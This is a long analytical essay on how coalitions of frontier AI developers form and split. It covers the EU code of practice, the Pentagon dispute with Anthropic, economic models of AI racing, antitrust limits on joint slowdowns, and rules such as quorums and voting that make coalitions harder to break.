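The weakness of these agreements is that their value depends on who is in power. Trump revoked his predecessor's AI directives within a week of returning to office, and in June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It may have changed its name again. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post by Britain's AISI, calls a US partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which would match Trump's order that officials stop saying "artificial".

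Both of the original signatories are among the Authority's planners, so their bilateral agreements don't seem to have reduced their interest in a common body, although a good agreement might have that effect. The British institute says it wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on best practice and isn't trying to impose requirements. A government that tests companies one at a time can therefore support a coalition as well as compete with it.

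### Meta and the European code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts had drafted after consulting companies and others. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a simple way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

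On 18 July, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the code because it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Other companies were still deciding whether to sign. If each company's decision had depended heavily on the others', more refusals should have followed.

Most of the other large developers signed. Anthropic announced a few days later that it intended to sign, and Google said on 30 July that it would too, despite its own complaints. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the part most relevant here.

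Meta's refusal set off no chain of departures like the one Barclays described when it left the bankers' climate alliance, likely because the benefit of signing came from the regulator. A company that signed got an easier relationship with the Commission, however many others signed.

The developers had no common position before the code, and Meta took no separate deal. Meta avoided commitments it disliked, especially outside the safety chapter, but it still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The code lost uniformity, because outsiders can't compare Meta's compliance with the other developers' on the same terms.

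### The Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI

The dispute over military use looks much more like divide and conquer, though a government department did the dividing. In 2025 the Department of Defense agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded that its suppliers permit any lawful use, and gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February.

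Amodei refused to drop the two limits. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could make defence contractors avoid it too. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for the department's classified networks.

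The two companies had something like a common position. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and he said the new contract respected both. Critics replied that the contract relied too much on existing law, which allows a good deal of surveillance. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI renegotiated it to add clearer wording on spying on Americans.

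Before the deadline, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees warned of this danger in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They argued that the department was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and asked their bosses to refuse together. This tactic is close to the one Rasmusen and colleagues described, including the short deadline. After the deal, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, and dozens of OpenAI and Google staff supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government in a court filing.

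A joint refusal would have been hard to sustain. The department needed only one good supplier, so every company would have had to refuse, and xAI had reportedly already accepted the department's terms. As in the four-member example with a quorum of four, one departure was enough to defeat the effort. The companies also had no agreement for OpenAI to break, and their lawyers would probably have warned them against making one.

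OpenAI gained a valuable contract, and the department gained a supplier and an example that could deter other developers from refusing. Anthropic lost government business, although its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. The developers also lost a chance to set a shared limit on military use that no customer could negotiate away. After Anthropic had already lost business for refusing, OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, which would have removed the unequal treatment that divide-and-conquer offers depend on.

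In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. By September, White House officials were holding regular calls with Anthropic's executives, and Amodei signed the Accord alongside OpenAI's president. Neither step settles Anthropic's position with the Pentagon. Anthropic and OpenAI kept cooperating despite the dispute, and within months they were negotiating the binding agreement to test each other's models.

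## Is a split always bad for safety?

Splitting a coalition harms safety if the coalition was holding back something dangerous, but it may be an improvement if the coalition mainly shielded its members from competitors. Economists published models in 2026 that support the first view, while a smaller developer, some paying subscribers and several American officials argued versions of the second.

### What a common limit on speed could be worth

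*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs racing through a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. Only one lab wins the main commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's chances of winning it.

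Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* means the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 corresponds to 75%.

Delay postpones the labs' income, so it is only worthwhile if it lowers the hazard enough. Gan assumes that income loses 0.25% of its value for each month it is late. If one rule sets the pace for all three labs, a month's delay therefore has to lower the hazard by at least 0.0025. A lab choosing its own pace needs a much bigger reduction before it will slow down:

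*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount of 0.25%. With three labs, multiplying *r* by *N* triples the common rule's threshold, because a lab that slows alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. The rest of the formula is what the lab loses in the contest. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs could win.

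In the main scenario, three racing labs each put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits the labs best, they put 0.06% into capability research and finish in 69 months, and the probability falls to about 6%. Lowering it to 4.1% would also require every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the probability would be 47%.

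A single cautious lab achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only a little:

| Cautious lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe if one lab is cautious | Probability if the rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Restraint by one lab brings only 27% to 30% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone.

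In a split, one lab would leave and the other two would keep to the rule. Gan averages the three labs' hazards, so if the lab that left went back to a 50% research share, the probability would be about 40%, much worse than 6% but much better than 75%. The split would also be hard to sustain, because each of the other two labs would gain by speeding up again.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the size of the prize, then set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The 69 months and the 6% are results that depend on all of these inputs. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 11.8%, no strength of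 contest can make labs race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a race at full speed.

Gan's model also predicts that the White House Accord would not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since the Accord leaves each lab free to choose its own speed. The estimate for audits is more informative. If audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Labs would undo part of the benefit by racing harder, putting the other 75% into capability research.

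### Can companies hold each other back without a rule?

Labs in Gan's model choose a pace once and stick to it, so they can't react when a rival speeds up, though real companies can. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

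Fudenberg and Koh call it racing when both firms go at full speed forever, and pacing when they advance together along the safety line. Which of these can last depends on the effective hazard, a single figure that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety line:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing can last
- between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, either can last
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but endless racing can't

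In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is ½, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. If the firms start level on the safety line, each gets a payoff of 0.40 if both pace forever and about 0.345 if both race forever, so both would prefer pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets about 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too. It therefore races unless it expects the rival to stop as well.

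A split would do the most damage in this middle range of danger, because each firm holds back only as long as it expects the other to. If one abandons a pacing agreement, both may end up racing permanently. If the danger is lower, a pacing agreement would probably fail even if nobody tried to break it. If it is higher, the firms have good reason to hold back even without a coalition. Nobody knows which range AI development is in.

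Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance only after some delay. If the delay is *L* months, a firm can race unseen and build a lead worth *L*(1 − *g*) months at full speed. In the example, a six-month delay gives it a three-month lead, which is secure by the time the rival responds. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough, even if the firms have no other reason to abandon it. If the effective hazard is above the higher cut-off, pacing can last however long the delay is.

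Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay. This would work only if the rival learned what the evaluator sees, so an evaluator that reports only to its host would not help. The terms on which evaluators may publish therefore matter for speed as well as honesty. The binding tests that OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated in 2026 would not help much either, because they cover models already on sale.

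Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether voluntary restraint can last, mainly because the companies in their models have different options. In Gan's model, a pledge to slow down fails because nobody can punish a lab that breaks it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a race can be enough to sustain restraint. But their model has only two firms, and a company would find it harder to watch five rivals than one.

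### More developers or fewer members?

Another model seems to show that a divided industry is more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and find that fragmentation raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that the race becomes riskier as more firms try to outpace one another. With enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect racing to hurt them, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway.

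Fragmentation here means more firms sharing a fixed pool of resources, not a change in coalition membership. If Meta left the Frontier Model Forum, the number of developers would stay the same. Gan gets a similar result by adding labs that each bring their own computing power, with the probability of catastrophe rising from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

A coalition rule that drives small developers out of business would reduce the number of competitors, which makes the race safer in these models. The rule's supporters could therefore welcome the same effect that its opponents complain about. The models don't include the harm to customers from having fewer suppliers, and Gan explicitly leaves out consumers' gains and losses.

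According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita thinks companies that ask for regulation may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to cut corners. If so, a rule can benefit a company and also make everybody safer, so the company's benefit is not enough to discredit the rule.

### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, distrusts the leading companies' motives. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, Gomez published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on Cohere's website. He agreed that AI needs safeguards but called the leaders' plan a cartel, because a handful of dominant companies would write everyone's rules and decide how fast the technology advances.

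Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Still only three were recognised 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car manufacturers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them.

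The car case fits the complaint better, since the manufacturers gained power over other businesses in the name of safety. The rating agencies are a better warning about auditors than about developers, because the companies whose securities they rated also paid them, as AI developers pay some of their evaluators. Recognising more agencies might not have solved that problem, because a company could then have picked whichever gave the best rating.

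A safety rule can help the firms that write it by hurting their competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a required set of tests costs every developer $20 million a year. A leader with 100 million subscribers pays 20 cents for each of them, while a rival with a million subscribers pays $20. If the rival earns only $15 a year from each subscriber, it has to close. If that lets the leader charge each subscriber $1 a year more, it collects an extra $100 million, five times what it spends on the tests, whether or not they make anybody safer.

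This only works if the small rival has to follow the rule. A voluntary code raises costs for the companies that sign it and lets outsiders undercut them, which is the free-riding problem again. The code starts to hurt outsiders when a law, a large customer or an insurer requires it. The Hassabis proposal and the plan for the Standards Authority would probably have exempted the small rival in the example, although the Authority's founders could later lower its threshold.

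Gan offers an argument for protecting open developers. In the model, labs slow to the coordinated pace on their own if each publishes its capability findings immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. Rules that discouraged openness could remove this reason to slow down. Gan adds that real releases fall well short of this ideal because they come late, leave some research private, and reach foreign competitors. Publishing a model's weights is also different from publishing the research behind it, so the argument only modestly supports open-weight developers.

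Benefits reserved for members can protect a coalition from a split, but they can also shut others out and look anticompetitive. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, lets a selected group use the company's Claude Mythos model to find and fix flaws in critical software. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, warns that this exclusive consortium could break antitrust law and become a front for a cartel.

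Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has shown some sympathy with the objection. On 15 September, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His point fits the example above, because an exemption would let the leaders agree on the terms and regulation would force outsiders to comply.

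A month earlier, Ferguson had thought competition between AI developers looked healthy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He worried more about companies with monopolies in chips, energy or construction squeezing the developers. Those suppliers are also the most likely to be the dominant firm that splits a coalition. An agency that concentrated on agreements between developers could therefore weaken a coalition while a more powerful supplier kept dealing with its members one by one.

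### The subscribers' lawsuit

Three days after Ferguson spoke, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies' agreement to slow down was largely made on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The subscribers also point to a July statement by senior staff at several labs about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would have been under competition.

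The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing privately to slow down, not to a company deciding to do so by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to private agreements between competitors is itself dangerous.

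Public statements of support are not obviously an agreement, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies went further. They might also struggle to prove that an agreement delayed any model. But they are customers who say they are getting a worse product, which is a more conventional antitrust injury than the lost advertising revenue X claimed in its failed suit over the Global Alliance for Responsible Media.

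The proposed slowdown also drew criticism from outside America. China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in the matter, because Amodei's essay also proposed widening America's lead over China. But a slowdown that leaves out Chinese developers would have the same weakness as one that leaves out an American competitor.

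### Which kinds of cooperation are legally risky?

The main American law here is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

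Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these tests to AI developers. He draws the four kinds of pausing in the table from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

| What the companies do | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share reports of incidents or build models for safety testing | Unlikely to raise serious concerns, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason |
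| Exchange prices, release dates or plans for products | Risky even without a formal agreement, because it can help them collude |
| Agree a minimum price for safer models, or divide up customers | Normally illegal *per se* |
| Pause individually, with no commitment to each other | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Sign a contract to pause when a model fails a test | Considerable risk, because it looks like a limit on output |
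| Hire the same auditor, and all pause when any company's model fails | Also risky, but independent, objective tests would help the companies defend it |
| Pause because a law requires it | No breach |

Joint testing is therefore fairly safe, unlike a joint pause. Standards for when a model needs more safeguards are harder to classify. A shared method for measuring biological risk resembles testing, but an agreement not to release models above a certain score is close to a pause.

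Officials from both parties seem to agree that the safer kinds of collaboration raise few antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, promised a meeting to any leading lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. The statement supports the Forum's threat reports, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development.

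Even threat reports have attracted antitrust attention. In April 2026, news broke that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop others from copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes Omeed Assefi, who was acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division that month, as saying that his team discussed information-sharing between AI companies every day.

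### What protection could the companies get?

Among several changes, Felstead suggests that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act makes courts apply the rule of reason to research ventures and to bodies that develop standards. Companies that notify the government under it can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and outside review.

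Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute, an American group, has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. That scope would help the Frontier Model Forum more clearly than it would help a coalition that wanted to slow down.

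The antitrust agencies could act faster than Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. These presumed some arrangements lawful, such as those where the partners had no more than 20% of a market, but the leading AI developers would probably have been too big to qualify. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has asked the agencies for new guidance that covers standards and safety testing. Mondaq's article mentions reports that the Justice Department is considering an update.

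A company can already ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Felstead suspects that labs had not asked for one because the department might decline to answer, which would leave them more exposed. A favourable letter doesn't bind the department in future, and neither a letter nor guidelines can stop customers from suing. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is more optimistic. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

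The companies want something broader, and have approached Congress and regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The disagreement is partly about different activities, so Kanter can be right that joint testing needs no exemption even if Amodei is right that joint pacing needs one.

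### How legal doubt divides a group

Uncertainty about the law can split a coalition even if its members would win in court. In the earlier example of six firms with a safety rule and a club benefit, each member gains only 1 by staying. Suppose losing an antitrust case would cost a member 30. A firm whose lawyers put the chance of losing at 2% expects to lose 0.6, so it stays. A firm whose lawyers put it at 5% expects to lose 1.5, so it leaves, and each remaining member loses 3.

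A firm that wants to break up the coalition could exploit this by complaining to a regulator or threatening to sue, which may be cheaper than buying out members. A member that wants to leave for commercial reasons could also claim that its lawyers advised it to, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

The AI companies have already taken different positions on the law. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working on safety together for several weeks and didn't need one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Indian Express. The disagreement evidently didn't stop them from talking, but a more cautious company might insist on a waiver before signing anything binding.

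Being sued together has also given the companies a reason to distance themselves from each other. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). SpaceXAI's attempt is weak evidence of a rift over safety, since companies routinely prefer arbitration to class actions.

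Antitrust authorities want ordinary cartels to split. The US Justice Department offers immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, so that each member fears the others will confess first. That fear is good for the public when the group exists to overcharge customers. The same fear would do harm in a group that was preventing accidents, and an official looking at a joint pause may not know which kind of group is behind it.

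### Testing and speed limits

A split can be acceptable for joint testing but dangerous for joint speed limits, because the two raise different problems. If a company leaves a testing group, the rest lose some information and find it harder to compare results, but they can carry on testing. If a second group forms, its tests may find flaws that the first group's missed, and outsiders can compare the two groups.

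Suppose the planned Standards Authority certified only auditors friendly to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A second body with wider membership could publish tougher requirements for auditors and embarrass the first into matching them, as rival schemes sometimes did in the garment and timber industries. But competition is likely to lower standards if developers can choose the easiest body to satisfy and customers can't tell the difference.

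When the rule is a speed limit, a second, looser one can't correct it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how far ahead the more advanced firm is, so two speed limits are in effect no stricter than the looser one. In Gan's model, the hazard is an average, so a slower group still reduces it. But the faster companies become more likely to win the prize at the slower group's expense, which gives its members good reason to give up.

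A speed limit on AI development could still favor the leading firms, since making every developer slow down equally would preserve their lead. A laggard that refused to sign might be protecting competition, endangering everyone, or both. Splitting the coalition would remove both the unfairness and the safety protection, so it would be better to change the limit or have the government set it. A legal requirement would also solve the antitrust problem and stop companies from leaving, although the leaders could still lobby over its terms.

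No AI coalition yet has a binding limit on how fast its members develop AI. The existing groups mostly cooperate in the ways that best survive a split and carry the least legal risk. A rival group that publishes its tests and lets small developers take part could therefore do some good now. If the leading companies agree to slow down, a rival group that allowed faster development would be much more dangerous, even if its complaints about the first group were fair.

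## Which rules make a coalition hard to split?

A coalition can't stop an outsider from making offers to its members, but its rules can make those offers more expensive. However, a rule that defeats one tactic may make another easier. The quorum is the clearest example, because a high one deters free riding while a low one forces an outsider to buy more departures.

### A high quorum against free riding

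The best-known work on free riding in coalitions concerns environmental treaties, which no court can force a country to obey. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that countries can leave whenever leaving benefits them. He concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a version of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to every country, and each further unit costs the country that cuts it more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, the point at which the next one would cost it 10. Countries that sign the treaty choose the cuts that are best for all signatories together, so they cut more as membership grows:

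| Signatories | Each signatory cuts | Each signatory gets | Each other country gets | All ten get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The treaty settles at three members. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. A member that left would still get 4,600, so it has no reason to leave.

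Barrett's treaty has no quorum clause. Its three members stay because if one left, the other two would cut only 80 units each. If one country left a treaty of all ten, the remaining nine would still cut 360 units each, and the country that left would get a payoff of 32,600 instead of 20,000. The remaining members always cut less when a country leaves, but in a large treaty that country saves far more by reducing its own cuts than it loses from theirs.

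Three signatories achieve about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring. With six countries and the same costs, three would again sign, but they would achieve 32% of the gain. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so it is a more hopeful case than climate change. FAO adds that other assumptions about costs and benefits produce stable treaties with anywhere from no countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, a large treaty is stable only if cooperation would add little.

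A coalition can also write the penalty into its rules. In the earlier example of six firms, following a safety rule costs a firm 10 and gives each of the six 3. Suppose the rule lapses unless a fixed number of firms comply. Firms can then leave safely until the group is down to its quorum:

| Quorum | Each complying firm gets | Each free rider gets | All six get | Cost of buying one member | Cost if free riders would step in |
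|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 48 | 8 | 8 |

With a quorum of six, every member is pivotal. A firm that leaves gets nothing instead of 8, so nobody free rides.

The last two columns give the cost to an outsider that makes all its offers at once. The group has already shrunk to its quorum, so one more departure ends the rule. But a free rider would rather start complying than see the rule lapse, so the outsider may have to pay off the possible replacements too. With a quorum of five, that means paying two firms 5 each. A quorum one short of full membership is then the hardest to break, and a quorum of four is the worst choice by every measure.

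Members may doubt that a high quorum will be enforced, though. If one of the six left, the other five would get 5 each by continuing and nothing by letting the coalition lapse, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause. A firm that expects this will leave. Barrett's paper includes a second model that excludes such empty threats by allowing only punishments that members would not prefer to drop when it came time to impose them. By that test only the quorum of four is credible here, because three firms would lose 1 each by continuing. A higher quorum needs backing that the members can't waive among themselves, such as a condition in a law.

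### A low quorum against buyers

Threat reports are different, because a firm that leaves stops receiving them. Free riding is then a small problem and buying is the main one. In the four-member example, sharing is worth 10 to each member, and the price formula (departures needed, times the benefit to each member) favours a low quorum. The table shows how much the outside firm must gain from a collapse before it is worth its while to cause one:

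| Quorum | Departures needed | Gain needed with offers all at once | Gain needed with offers one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | More than 30 | More than 20 |
| 3 | 2 | More than 20 | More than 10 |
| 4 | 1 | More than 10 | More than 10 |

The outside firm, which gains 15, breaks every quorum here except a quorum of two if it can approach members one at a time. The coalition with a quorum of two also survives if two members leave for their own reasons.

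Members can make it easier for a coalition to continue with few firms by keeping a shared archive of past reports and not requiring everyone's approval to continue. They can also avoid clauses that raise the quorum by accident, such as one that ends the agreement when anyone leaves. Writing a low quorum into the agreement isn't enough, because two firms must still find the work useful.

So one group shouldn't run both kinds of work under one quorum. Threat reports need a low quorum, and costly thresholds need a high one with some outside enforcement. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, proposed something similar for the climate, with separate but linked agreements for individual gases. In an AI coalition, a firm that abandons the thresholds might also lose the threat reports. That would discourage firms from leaving, but it would also leave a developer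 less informed about attacks on its own models, which could hurt everybody.

### Who gets a vote?

Some firms would rather control a coalition than leave it, and the simplest way to try is to send more people or sign up their own subsidiaries. Giving each corporate group one vote counters this. In July 2007, after complaints that Qualcomm's consultants were voting together in the IEEE's mobile broadband group, 802.20, the committee overseeing the group replaced individual votes with one vote per organisation. The IEEE approved the group's standard the following June. However, independent engineers who had voted on their own judgement now counted only through an employer or client.

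Counting votes by organisation doesn't protect a coalition if a firm can recruit other organisations to join. In 2007 Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt its Office document format, Office Open XML. National standards bodies cast the votes, and in several countries Microsoft's business partners joined the committees that decided how to vote. In Sweden more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined shortly before the decision, and the committee voted yes. A Microsoft employee had written to Swedish partners offering marketing support, which the company later called a mistake. Sweden's standards institute then cancelled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

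IBM, which backed a competing format, campaigned against Microsoft, so partners weren't the only source of pressure. But Microsoft's format failed its first ballot because ISO required more than a simple majority. At least two-thirds of the countries taking full part in the work had to approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast could be against. In that ballot, 53% of the countries taking full part approved, and 26% of all votes cast were against. The format passed in 2008, after changes to the text, with 75% approval and 14% opposition.

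The ISO ballot suggests that a supermajority can delay a well-resourced firm by several months and secure some improvements, but probably can't stop one that keeps trying. A waiting period before new members can vote would have kept the late Swedish recruits from voting, although a patient firm could have its partners join earlier.

ANSI, the institute that accredits American standards bodies, bars any single organisation or interest group from dominating the process. Usually no interest category, such as producers or users, may hold a majority of the seats, and for safety standards the limit is one-third. The Frontier Model Forum would exceed both limits, since developers hold every seat on its board. Adding customers, academics and insurers would make the Forum harder for one developer to control, but members may not want to share their weaknesses with them.

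### Supermajorities and delay

Under a unanimity rule, a dominant firm can block a whole coalition by winning over one member. Relaxing the rule has been hard to analyse because a slow process may also be a careful one. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, working paper 2009, journal article 2012) models this trade-off.

Two firms each back a proposal, and each knows the quality of only its own. Both would accept either proposal rather than have none, but each gets more if its own wins. Neither can pay the other to give in, so each holds out until one does. The firm with the better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and its proposal wins. The delay grows with vested interest, which is how much larger the winner's share is than the loser's.

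Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who doesn't know which proposal is better but can end the deadlock by picking one at random. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a firm gets twice as much from a given standard when the standard is its own. Their formulas then give the following results, as shares of the value that members would get if they adopted the better proposal at once:

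- tossing a coin immediately: 75%
- letting the firms fight it out: 80%
- letting them hold out for a while, then tossing a coin: 86%

The neutral party should step in once every firm whose quality is below one-third would have given up. By then the delay has used up about 11% of the value.

In practice, the neutral party could be a participant with a casting vote, which a supermajority rule makes possible. Farrell and Simcoe note that OASIS, a software standards consortium, lets two-thirds of its members approve a proposal if no more than a quarter object. They also suggest reducing vested interest directly, for instance through patent licensing rules.

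The model fits disputes over test methods better than disputes over thresholds. A developer that would rather have no threshold loses nothing by stalling, so its willingness to wait isn't evidence that its proposal is good. A supermajority rule is even more useful against such a member, but a voluntary coalition can outvote a member only as long as that member still prefers to stay.

### People and shared tools

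A cooling-off period would make it harder to weaken a coalition by hiring its staff. American law has required one in financial auditing since 2002. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

This rule would be awkward to apply to AI evaluators. If a developer hired METR's lead tester and METR then had to stop evaluating it for a year, the developer would be rid of a critic and METR would lose its access. A better version would bar only the person who moved from dealing with their old colleagues, and make the developer pay for a replacement evaluator. Members can't just promise not to hire each other's staff, because antitrust law is strict about such promises. In 2010 the US Justice Department made six companies, including Apple, Google and Intel, give up agreements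 not to approach each other's staff. California, where several leading developers are based, also refuses to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

No research seems to have tested whether cooling-off periods protect a coalition. They can also delay the spread of useful knowledge, which the telecoms research shows people carry with them when they change jobs.

Shared tools are easier to protect. In the earlier example, buying the laboratory that checked the members' threat reports cut the price of two departures from 20 to 12. If a neutral body owned the test sets, procedures and records, and could hire another laboratory, the purchase might cut the value of sharing only from 10 to 8, instead of to 6. Two departures would then cost 16, more than the firm's gain of 15.

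The Linux Foundation plays this role for many open-source projects, including Nvidia's alliance. Promptfoo's open licence gives its users similar protection now that OpenAI owns the company. Test questions are a harder case because published questions can end up in a model's training data, so someone the members trust has to keep them secret.

### Rules about separate deals

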